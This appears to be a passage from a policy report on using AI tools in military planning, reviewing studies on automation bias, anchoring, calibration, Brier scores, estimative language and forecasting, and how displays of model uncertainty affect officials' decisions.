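*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on teaching decisions and found that professional experience helped only a little against wrong AI advice. When an AI gave a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay people 75.5%. When the AI's only explanation was written reasoning, the tutors no longer did significantly better. Some people would have been wrong anyway, but those who saw no AI suggestion made fewer of these mistakes. Planners have reason to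 worry about the result for written reasoning, because a language model can write a plausible argument for almost any recommendation.

People don't follow AI advice on everything, however. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made a decision about helping others, with real rewards at stake, after talking to a chatbot, another participant or nobody. They liked the chatbot's advice better than the human advice, but neither changed what they did. Perhaps people hold their values more firmly than their guesses about facts. If so, a leader might resist a machine's advice about which risks are worth taking but still accept its estimate of what the enemy is about to do.

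### The first answer on the screen

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or option they see. If a model writes the first draft of a plan, officers may spend their time improving it and never ask whether a different kind of plan would be better. The 67% in Tao's experiment may have worked as an anchor, since it raised people's own estimates. In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and mostly kept it.

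These experiments differ in too many ways to show that the order made the difference. Still, they suggest a simple precaution: having staff write down their own assessment before they open the tool's. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into two main groups: those that push users to consider the evidence for themselves, and those that help users judge how reliable the tool is, for instance by displaying its certainty. Writing an assessment first belongs to the first group. Its drawback is that people can also become attached to their own first answer and reject good advice.

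AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

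In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it was about 30 on a scale of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The AI users answered more questions but got fewer right, so the wrong advice must have replaced some correct answers that people would have reached by themselves.

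Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. These incentives, with a reminder before every question, raised the share of declined answers from 2% to 8% among people with AI, and from 32% to 41% among people without it. Those with AI also consulted it less and gave more correct answers. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it would in planning software that fills in a recommendation. Without money at stake, people declined to answer only 1% of the time when they saw advice, compared with 35% when they did not.

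Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and trusting a chatbot about a film may have seemed reasonable to them. Nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right, and the stakes in a war are far higher than ten cents. The finding still matters for planning, because "We don't know whether they will retaliate" is often the most accurate thing an intelligence officer can say, and it should lead to a more cautious plan than a confident guess would.

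### Letting users see the tool fail

Tao's experiment also tested a remedy, which was to let people see the tool fail obviously once in training. These people then launched about as rarely as those who had no tool, and the false warning no longer significantly raised their estimates of the danger. Any staff could copy this by planting a serious error in an exercise.

It isn't clear, though, that these people had become better judges of the tool. The last warning was false, so someone who had learned to ignore the tool completely would have done just as well. The experiment also needed a true warning to test whether people still listened. And it tested them directly after the training, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last when officers might use a tool for months between exercises.

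In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked on diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, even though they might seem more alarming.

People can learn too narrow a lesson from seeing a machine fail, as an older experiment shows. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported on 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two faults during training.

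When the aid later missed a fault for the first time, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. By the second miss the gap had almost closed, presumably because everyone had learned from the first. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, about 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked up all the data they needed to prove it wrong.

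Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that matters. Officers who have caught wrong unit names, as the staff at Fort Polk did, may still accept a bad forecast of how an enemy will react. Forecasts are also harder to train on. Tao's participants learned the outcome of each crisis within minutes, but real crises seldom give such clear feedback. Instructors would therefore have to write cases with a flaw they can demonstrate afterwards.

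### Skills that fade

Checking a plan takes much the same skill as writing one, and officers who leave the writing to software may lose that skill. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) warns that this loss, combined with shorter decision times, could strengthen the biases that already push leaders towards aggressive choices. Rautenbach offers this as an argument rather than an experimental result, and wants researchers to run simple wargames dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI advice, to see how the advice changes decisions. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would also have to follow the same planners for months or years, which none of the experiments above did.

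A related problem, according to National Academies slides on human-machine teams, is that people who only supervise an automated system lose track of the situation and struggle to take over when it fails. One remedy in the slides is to let the software help assess the situation but leave the decision to people. This reduces both the damage from a failure and the benefit of the automation. The Fort Polk staff made a similar choice when they drafted their courses of action by hand, which also kept them in practice.

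### The Minab school strike

A disputed case from the war with Iran shows how hard automation bias is to identify afterwards. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations mission's report of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

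Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The military opened an investigation in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*) but had published no findings by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026).

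David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have checked the recommendation. If a reviewer had newer images but approved the target without looking at them, this was automation bias. If the reviewers had only the old images, a careful officer might also have approved the strike, and the main fault lay in the intelligence.

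## Can a model say how unsure it is?

An officer who must approve a machine's advice can check it better if the advice shows where it is weakest. US intelligence agencies already expect this of human analysts under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, wrote the directive for people, but a buyer of planning software could copy most of it into a contract.

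### What the tool would have to state

For each major judgment, the directive asks analysts to say how likely the event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that estimate. They should also state the assumptions their argument depends on, explain what follows if those are wrong, and, where appropriate, list indicators, which are developments that would change the judgment if detected.

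Suppose a staff is considering a blockade. A tool that met this standard might estimate a 65% chance that the other side fires on a ship within two weeks. It would report low confidence in that estimate because the evidence consists of two intercepted messages, both a month old. It would also show that the estimate assumes the other side's leaders expect a long blockade, and that it would fall if their tankers began to take another route. An officer can act on each part of that answer, for example by asking for newer intercepts or having someone watch the tankers, whereas "a manageable risk of retaliation" would give the officer nothing to check.

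Analysts may express likelihood in words, but only in words from a fixed list, each with its own range.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
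| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence levels have caused more trouble. Confidence is separate from likelihood. A 50% forecast about a little-known foreign leader, for example, deserves much less confidence than the same figure for a coin toss. The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that the two aren't confused, but it doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence.

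According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, later released by ODNI (2024), most agencies used the same three confidence levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Senior readers struggled to understand the levels. New guidance in 2013 and the revised directive in 2015 didn't end the confusion, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. Analysts also can't completely separate confidence from likelihood. The paper gives the example of a "low confidence" judgment that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour, which makes no sense because weak evidence can't support near-certainty.

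A tool that printed "moderate confidence" would have all these problems too. It would be better to require the tool to give facts an officer can use to judge the evidence, such as how many independent sources there are, how old they are and what is missing.

The word "confidence" could also mislead a buyer, because in research on language models it usually means the probability that the model's answer is right, which is closer to the directive's likelihood. A vendor could truthfully advertise well-tested confidence scores that contain no information about the evidence. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) proposes prompts that are closer to the directive's sense, because they ask the model how uncertain it is about the probability itself.

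### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes over many forecasts. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance will happen. A single event can't show whether a probability was right, since something with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten.

The Brier score measures how close a set of forecasts came to what happened. For each forecast, *p* is the stated probability, between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the squared difference, (*p* − *y*)², averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores zero.

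Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 90% each time scores 0.01 on each of the seven and 0.81 on each of the other three, an average of 0.25. One who said 70% each time scores 0.09 and 0.49, an average of 0.21. Someone who said 50% every time would also average 0.25, so the overconfident forecaster did no better than that.

More generally, if a share *q* of the events happen and the forecaster always says *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². In the example, the first part is 0.21 whatever the forecaster says. The second part is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.2², or 0.04, for the forecaster who said 90%. This penalty is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggeration always makes the average score worse.

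Forecasters also score better if they can distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Someone who said 90% before each of the seven events that happened and 10% before each of the three that didn't would score 0.01. A tool that answers every question with the long-run average may be perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help identify which crisis is dangerous.

### Asking for a number

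The simplest way to gauge a model's uncertainty is to ask it for a probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions needed exact calculation or a mental picture of moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or a fact nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

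Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the only human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models in the test. A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer model will give more accurate confidence estimates.

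The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, often giving 25% when they were right more often than that. This is the safer kind of error, but the underconfidence may not carry over to questions about an enemy's intentions. Those can be just as unknowable, but they look like questions a clever analyst could answer, while the answer to a question about a kiosk is obviously a guess.

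Small models are much worse at stating how unsure they are. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A unit that switches to a small model because its network is down could get worse advice, with no warning of when to doubt it.

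Developers can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its own accuracy and steers its stated confidence to match, which substantially reduced calibration error. This requires access to the model's internals, which a ministry renting the model from a company may not have. Training on real outcomes also helps. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), it cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 17 percentage points to 5. But wars between major powers, unlike supply chain disruptions, are too rare to provide many outcomes to train on.

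### Reading its words

Many users never ask a model for a numerical probability and instead rely on its estimative language, words such as "likely" or "almost certain". Tang, Shen and Kejriwal asked several models what probability each of 17 such phrases stood for, and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people (*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, 2024, since published in npj Complexity). The models differed significantly from people on 13 of the 17 phrases, according to Ballon's University of Southern California article *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*.

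People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it at about four-fifths. On the directive's scale, two-thirds is near the middle of "likely" and four-fifths is on the border with "very likely". People and GPT-4 gave similar figures for phrases at the extremes, such as "almost certain". GPT-4's typical figure for "we doubt" differed by 40 percentage points between English and Chinese prompts, which could confuse allies who use the same tool in different languages.

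Models newer than GPT-4 show a milder version of the same problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked 11 expressions of probability in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give the other expressions higher numbers. The gap was widest for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The directive's list omits that word.

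The upward shift is most dangerous when the model describes a bad outcome as improbable. If it writes that retaliation is "unlikely", the reader will probably assume a lower chance than the model would give if asked for a number.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether models use words consistently. Each model turned a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turned the phrase back into a number. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27 points for Mistral-7B, a small model. Answering "50" every time would have given an expected error of 25 points, slightly better than Mistral-7B's result.

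A model's hedges still give information about how unsure it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 80 models and found that the hedges in their answers were better calibrated than the numbers they stated or the probabilities they assigned internally to each word. An evaluator with thousands of answers can use this information, but an officer with one sentence can't. The officer would be safer with software that asks the model for a number and prints the directive's matching term beside it, so that the model doesn't choose the word.

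Models also rewrite other people's estimates. In Ballon's example, a doctor notes that serious side effects are "unlikely", and the AI turns this into an email warning the patient of "a meaningful risk". Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. A model that summarises intelligence reports could therefore shift an analyst's estimate towards its own, and nobody would notice unless they opened the original. A simple precaution is to have the software copy the analyst's term and range unchanged.

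### Asking the same question again

In the nuclear benchmark, models often recommended a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next. Such disagreement shows that a model's recommendation is uncertain, even if each answer sounds certain. A buyer can measure this disagreement by repeating runs, without the vendor's help.

If a model predicts an attack in three runs out of five, that doesn't mean the chance of an attack is 60%. A model that put the chance at 60% and had to answer yes or no should answer yes every time. Staff should ask for a probability in each run and check how much the probabilities vary.

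Agreement between a model's runs doesn't show that its answer is right, as MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* warns. Only a record of scored forecasts exposes overconfidence, so a buyer needs that record as well.

Combining forecasts from several different systems may help a little. In a spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the best bot (an AI program that enters forecasts) scored −4.5 against a team of professionals, where zero would be a tie. Combined forecasts from the best two to ten bots scored about −2, though the difference could be chance. Adding dozens of weaker bots made the result worse.

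### Forecasting tournaments

AI forecasts of world events have improved a lot in a year. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question. By spring 2026 the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the summer lead at 0.26 points, far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

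A second comparison, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. It continuously tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. However, the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do now.

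Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the entrants are given the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. The superforecasters hadn't clearly beaten it either, so this doesn't refute the claim of parity. The finding still matters to planners, because no public market sets a price on a secret crisis.

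### Why a crisis is different

Typical Metaculus questions are about how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date. Forecasters can consult public news and recent precedents, and they learn the answer within months. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, but it could lead a tool to miss the start of a war.

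*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o had to predict whether conflict would escalate in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It predicted no escalation every time, so it was right in 115 cases (96%) but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that wasn't given the country's name caught all five, but it also raised about 17 false alarms, judging by its published score. In countries with little coverage, a Llama model made the opposite mistake and always predicted escalation.

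Today's models would surely do better than GPT-4o. But when crises are rare, a forecaster can have an excellent record and still fail in the few cases that matter most. The Brier score partly hides this weakness. By the formula above, saying 1% when the true chance is 5% worsens the score by only 0.0016 on average, although a president would care a great deal about a fivefold difference in the risk of nuclear war.

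Real crises are also too few to expose a badly calibrated tool. Suppose a tool gives an event a 90% chance in each of ten crises, and the event happens in seven. A perfectly calibrated tool would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time, so ten crises wouldn't be enough to show that the tool is miscalibrated. The armed forces may also have replaced the model several times before they have seen ten crises.

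Planners also ask what will happen *if* they act, which is harder to predict. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but still ranked AI below the best superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If governments impose blockades mostly when war is already close, war will often follow a blockade that didn't cause it. To isolate the effects of a decision, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. Researchers can't rerun a real crisis this way, and skill at the game may not carry over to real crises.

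### Is a number false precision?

Critics object that a figure such as 65% implies knowledge that nobody has. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that numbers can suggest unwarranted precision, especially when they come from machines, and that people who are bad with numbers may misread them. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that checks such as calibration work reasonably well for "puzzles", which have a right answer, but help least with "mysteries", such as what an enemy intends.

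Researchers have tested the objection on 888,328 human forecasts about world politics. They replaced the exact numbers with broader categories like those that common expressions convey, including the terms recommended to intelligence analysts, and accuracy consistently fell. The result didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule. So the detail that critics call arbitrary contained information. For example, 57% and 79% are both "likely" on the directive's scale, but on average forecasters had reasons for choosing one over the other.

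Using a word instead of a number can lose little accuracy on any one forecast. If 79% is exactly right, replacing it with the middle of the "likely" range adds only about 0.013 to the expected Brier score. The stronger argument for numbers is that readers who see "likely" still imagine some probability, and two readers may imagine different ones without knowing it. Giving a precise number doesn't imply certainty, since a 65% forecast leaves a 35% chance that the event won't happen. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser have run experiments on the separate question of whether numbers lead officials to better decisions.

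The objection applies more strongly to machines. The 888,328 forecasts came from people, whereas a language model will produce "63.7%" for almost any question when prompted for a figure. That precision deserves trust only as far as the model's record on similar questions supports it. A sensible display would round to the nearest five percentage points, since people tend to read such figures as approximate, according to Ulmer and colleagues. It would need finer steps near zero, where the difference between 1% and 5% matters. It would also show, beside the figure, how many of the model's forecasts of the same kind have been scored.

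For the question of whether a nuclear-armed rival will back down, that count will usually be zero, and the officer should see the zero. Pfaff's point holds in such a case because the probability is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is still worth writing down. If the tool gives 65% and the intelligence officer's own estimate is 30%, the intelligence officer can see the disagreement and look into the reasons for it. The disagreement might have gone unnoticed if both estimates had been given as "possible".

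## Does stated uncertainty change what decision-makers do?

A stated probability is useful only if it changes what readers do. Critics who consider numbers falsely precise also fear that they lead to worse decisions, since a leader who mistakes a guess for a measurement might take risks that a vaguer warning would have prevented. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear on national security officials in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*.

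### Words and numbers in a hostage rescue

The 407 officials were students at two American military schools, the National War College and Air University. About 62% were serving US officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels or their naval equivalents. Another 25% were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies, and 13% were foreign officers. The researchers also surveyed 3,017 people online.

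In the first experiment, participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to a local force fighting insurgents. They rated their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. The researchers chose at random whether to give them the probabilities as words or as percentages.

In one version of the rescue, analysts think it "likely" (65%) that Islamic State is holding three American aid workers at a compound in Syria. If so, special forces are "very likely" (80%) to get them out alive. There is an "even chance" (50%) that American soldiers will be wounded or killed, and harm to civilians is "unlikely" (35%). Both groups also read that these judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information.

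Percentages made people more cautious than words did. Among 199 officials who read only this scenario, average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with percentages, while support for waiting was 3.1 and 4.1. Online, percentages lowered support by about half a point across all the scenarios. The result was weaker for the other 208 officials. Percentages lowered their support by 0.9 points in this version of the rescue but by only 0.1 overall, and the overall drop could easily be chance. Participants given percentages were slightly more confident in their ability to weigh the risks, but this could also be chance.

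The particular numbers may explain part of the effect. Friedman and colleagues cite a review of how people usually interpret such words, which found that "unlikely" means about 16%. Officers who read that harm to civilians was "unlikely" may therefore have imagined half the risk that the other group saw as a percentage. The review's figures for "likely" and "very likely" are also slightly more favourable to the raid than the percentages in the scenario. If this is the reason, the words led officers to underestimate the danger, which is a good argument for numbers. But numbers might also make leaders bolder when the true risk is lower than the word suggests.

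The experiment can't show whether caution was the better choice, because the scenarios had no outcomes. Friedman and colleagues point out that a government should sometimes act on incomplete information. But their results are strong evidence against the fear that percentages push officials into risky action.

Numbers worked less well when participants had to produce them. In a second experiment, 208 of the officials and about half of the online group judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The researchers rounded the percentages to the same seven steps as the words to make the comparison fair. The officials' Brier scores were 14% worse with percentages, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Their percentages were 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for the words. The weakest forecasters accounted for most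 of the gap in scores, and the better half showed no significant difference.

### The Pentagon's experiment of 1976

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had already tried giving percentages to real readers. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the idea to senior defence officials tired of phrases such as "it is believed". One of them complained that reports often mentioned the limits of the intelligence only deep in the text, in footnotes or in annexes. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director during the trial, thought analysts should be able to give percentages if weather forecasters could.

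From January 1976, selected reports gave a percentage for each judgment and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers and received 128 replies. Most respondents favoured the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgments in one series of reports.

The practice continued until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years. Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but thinks one of the main reasons was that its supporters left. The deputy secretary of defense who had pushed for it left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. The next director had doubted that it could be done or would be useful. An analyst who wrote some of the reports blamed a lack of training and inconsistent tracking of which judgments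 came true. There was also little demand from readers. In a study published in April 1977 and based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, nobody mentioned the percentages as an example to follow. By 2015 the agency's guidance ruled out percentages.

The survey asked readers whether they found the percentages useful, not what they did with them. Many said the figures increased their confidence in the agency's judgment and made briefings more credible. This is close to critics' fear that a percentage can make a judgment more convincing without making it more accurate. The unpopularity of the letters is also concerning, because readers cared less about the quality of the evidence than about how likely an event was, and evidence quality matters even more when the estimate comes from a language model. A repeat of the trial with an AI tool should record decisions and outcomes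 as well as opinions.

### Uncertainty beside an AI's answer

Language models can attach uncertainty to a whole answer, to each step of an argument or to single words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared these options in a study of 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with an AI's help. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants could check any answer by following links or searching the web.

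One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score (the researchers call this relation-level uncertainty). The fourth saw the answer with words shaded red, with darker shading where the model's choice of word was less certain.

Shading the words the model was less sure of made people agree with the AI in 73% of cases, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. Perhaps the unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them. But the shading shows how sure the model was of its choice of word, not whether the statement is true.

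The uncertainty diagram didn't raise agreement, but people who saw it checked outside sources less. They followed links at a rate of 0.32 per question, compared with 0.56 for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web at a rate of 0.25, compared with 0.34. They were also less confident in their own answers. They seem to have used the diagram instead of looking things up, which would be dangerous for a staff officer because the diagram's scores come from the same model as the answer.

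None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. All four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly. This may be due more to the scores than to the displays, since the researchers deliberately kept scores that were often overconfident when the model was wrong. The displays also differed in how the model calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences in results.

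A written explanation of the model's reasoning carries a similar risk. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached its answer, and may then give people unjustified confidence.

People can also mistake a careful manner for accuracy. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants whose model asked clarifying questions before answering agreed with 76% of its correct responses, compared with 61% among participants whose model asked none. But they also agreed with more of its wrong responses, 52% compared with 39%. A planning tool should ask for missing facts, but its users may then trust its mistakes more.

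### A hedge in the wrong place

Many chatbots express uncertainty with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". To find out when this helps, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a human player described a piece and an AI picked one and reported what it had done. Participants decided from the AI's message whether to accept the move. Most could not see the board, and the AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

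| What the AI's message contained | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Added description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people couldn't distinguish right moves from wrong ones. A precise description of the piece helped a lot, even though it expressed no doubt. Hedges helped even more when the researchers, who knew the answers, added them only to wrong moves. People then judged the moves about as well as a group that could see the board.

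A real tool can't identify which of its answers are wrong, so the researchers also placed hedges wherever the model's uncertainty estimates were high. About three in ten of these hedges were on correct moves. Compared with the description alone, they made people reject many more correct moves and only a few more wrong ones. The combined effect was too small to rule out chance, but hedges based on the model's estimates clearly worked much worse than those the researchers chose themselves.

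The same could happen in a planning cell. If a tool hedges a correct prediction that a port will stay open, but states flatly and wrongly that the enemy won't respond, its wording will steer officers away from the good advice and towards the bad. Before a ministry turns on a feature that displays uncertainty, it should test whether the feature leads officers to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice.

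The exact wording also matters. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between the last two may be smaller than it looks. Still, a model that chooses its phrases freely could change how much officers rely on it even when the evidence hasn't changed. This is another reason to have the software print a number with a term from a fixed list.

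Even a well-placed warning helps only if the reader can act on it. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly relied more on an AI's high-confidence recommendations, yet made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI. Officers may also know no more than the model about what a foreign leader intends. In that case, the warning needs to lead to another step, such as asking for new intelligence or choosing a plan that works either way.

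### Asking for the officer's estimate first

Software could guard against anchoring by requiring officers to enter their own probability before it reveals the model's, but their own estimate may be inaccurate. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, so using words didn't eliminate the overconfidence.

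A strong first opinion can also make people reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions before they saw an AI's answer. The more confident they were, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. After seeing the AI's answers, they were right about half the time, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time.

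Brief training can reduce the overconfidence. Friedman had some officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read the text. Even the trained officials did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. The survey doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

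The wording of the software's questions also matters. Friedman asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true and others how likely the opposite was. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but they came to 110%, because people tend to believe whichever possibility they are asked about. A form that asks only "How likely is retaliation?" may therefore inflate the estimate. A better form would list several responses, including no response, and make the officer divide 100% among them.

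Together, these results support asking for the officer's estimate first, if the officer has had some training and the form covers several outcomes. The officer should then have to explain any large disagreement with the model, with no presumption about who is right. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, so a staff should try it in exercises before making it compulsory.

### Do leaders ignore caveats?

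In the experiments by Friedman and colleagues, officials used the probabilities they received, generally supporting operations with good odds and opposing those with poor ones. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA in the early 1970s, admitted that his analysts had sometimes failed to acknowledge uncertainty, but remarked that readers "seldom show gratitude" when analysts do acknowledge it, and many intelligence officers would agree.

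Caveats sometimes never reach leaders. The Butler Review, a British inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, found that several key judgments before the 2003 war didn't properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by two British intelligence bodies, starts from that failure. The researchers consulted 30 people, mainly analysts and other officials, and ran an exercise on election security with 16 senior officials. These officials were more willing to trust AI to spot an event than to explain its cause, and trusted it more when other sources agreed.

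Hughes and colleagues recommend a main assessment that any reader can understand, with technical details available on request. They also recommend that experts offer leaders a short briefing on the AI's limits before a high-stakes meeting. This seems sensible, provided that the probability and the most serious weakness stay in the main text. If they are available only on request, the footnote problem of the 1970s will return. The study shows what officials think they need, but the researchers didn't test whether such briefings change officials' decisions.

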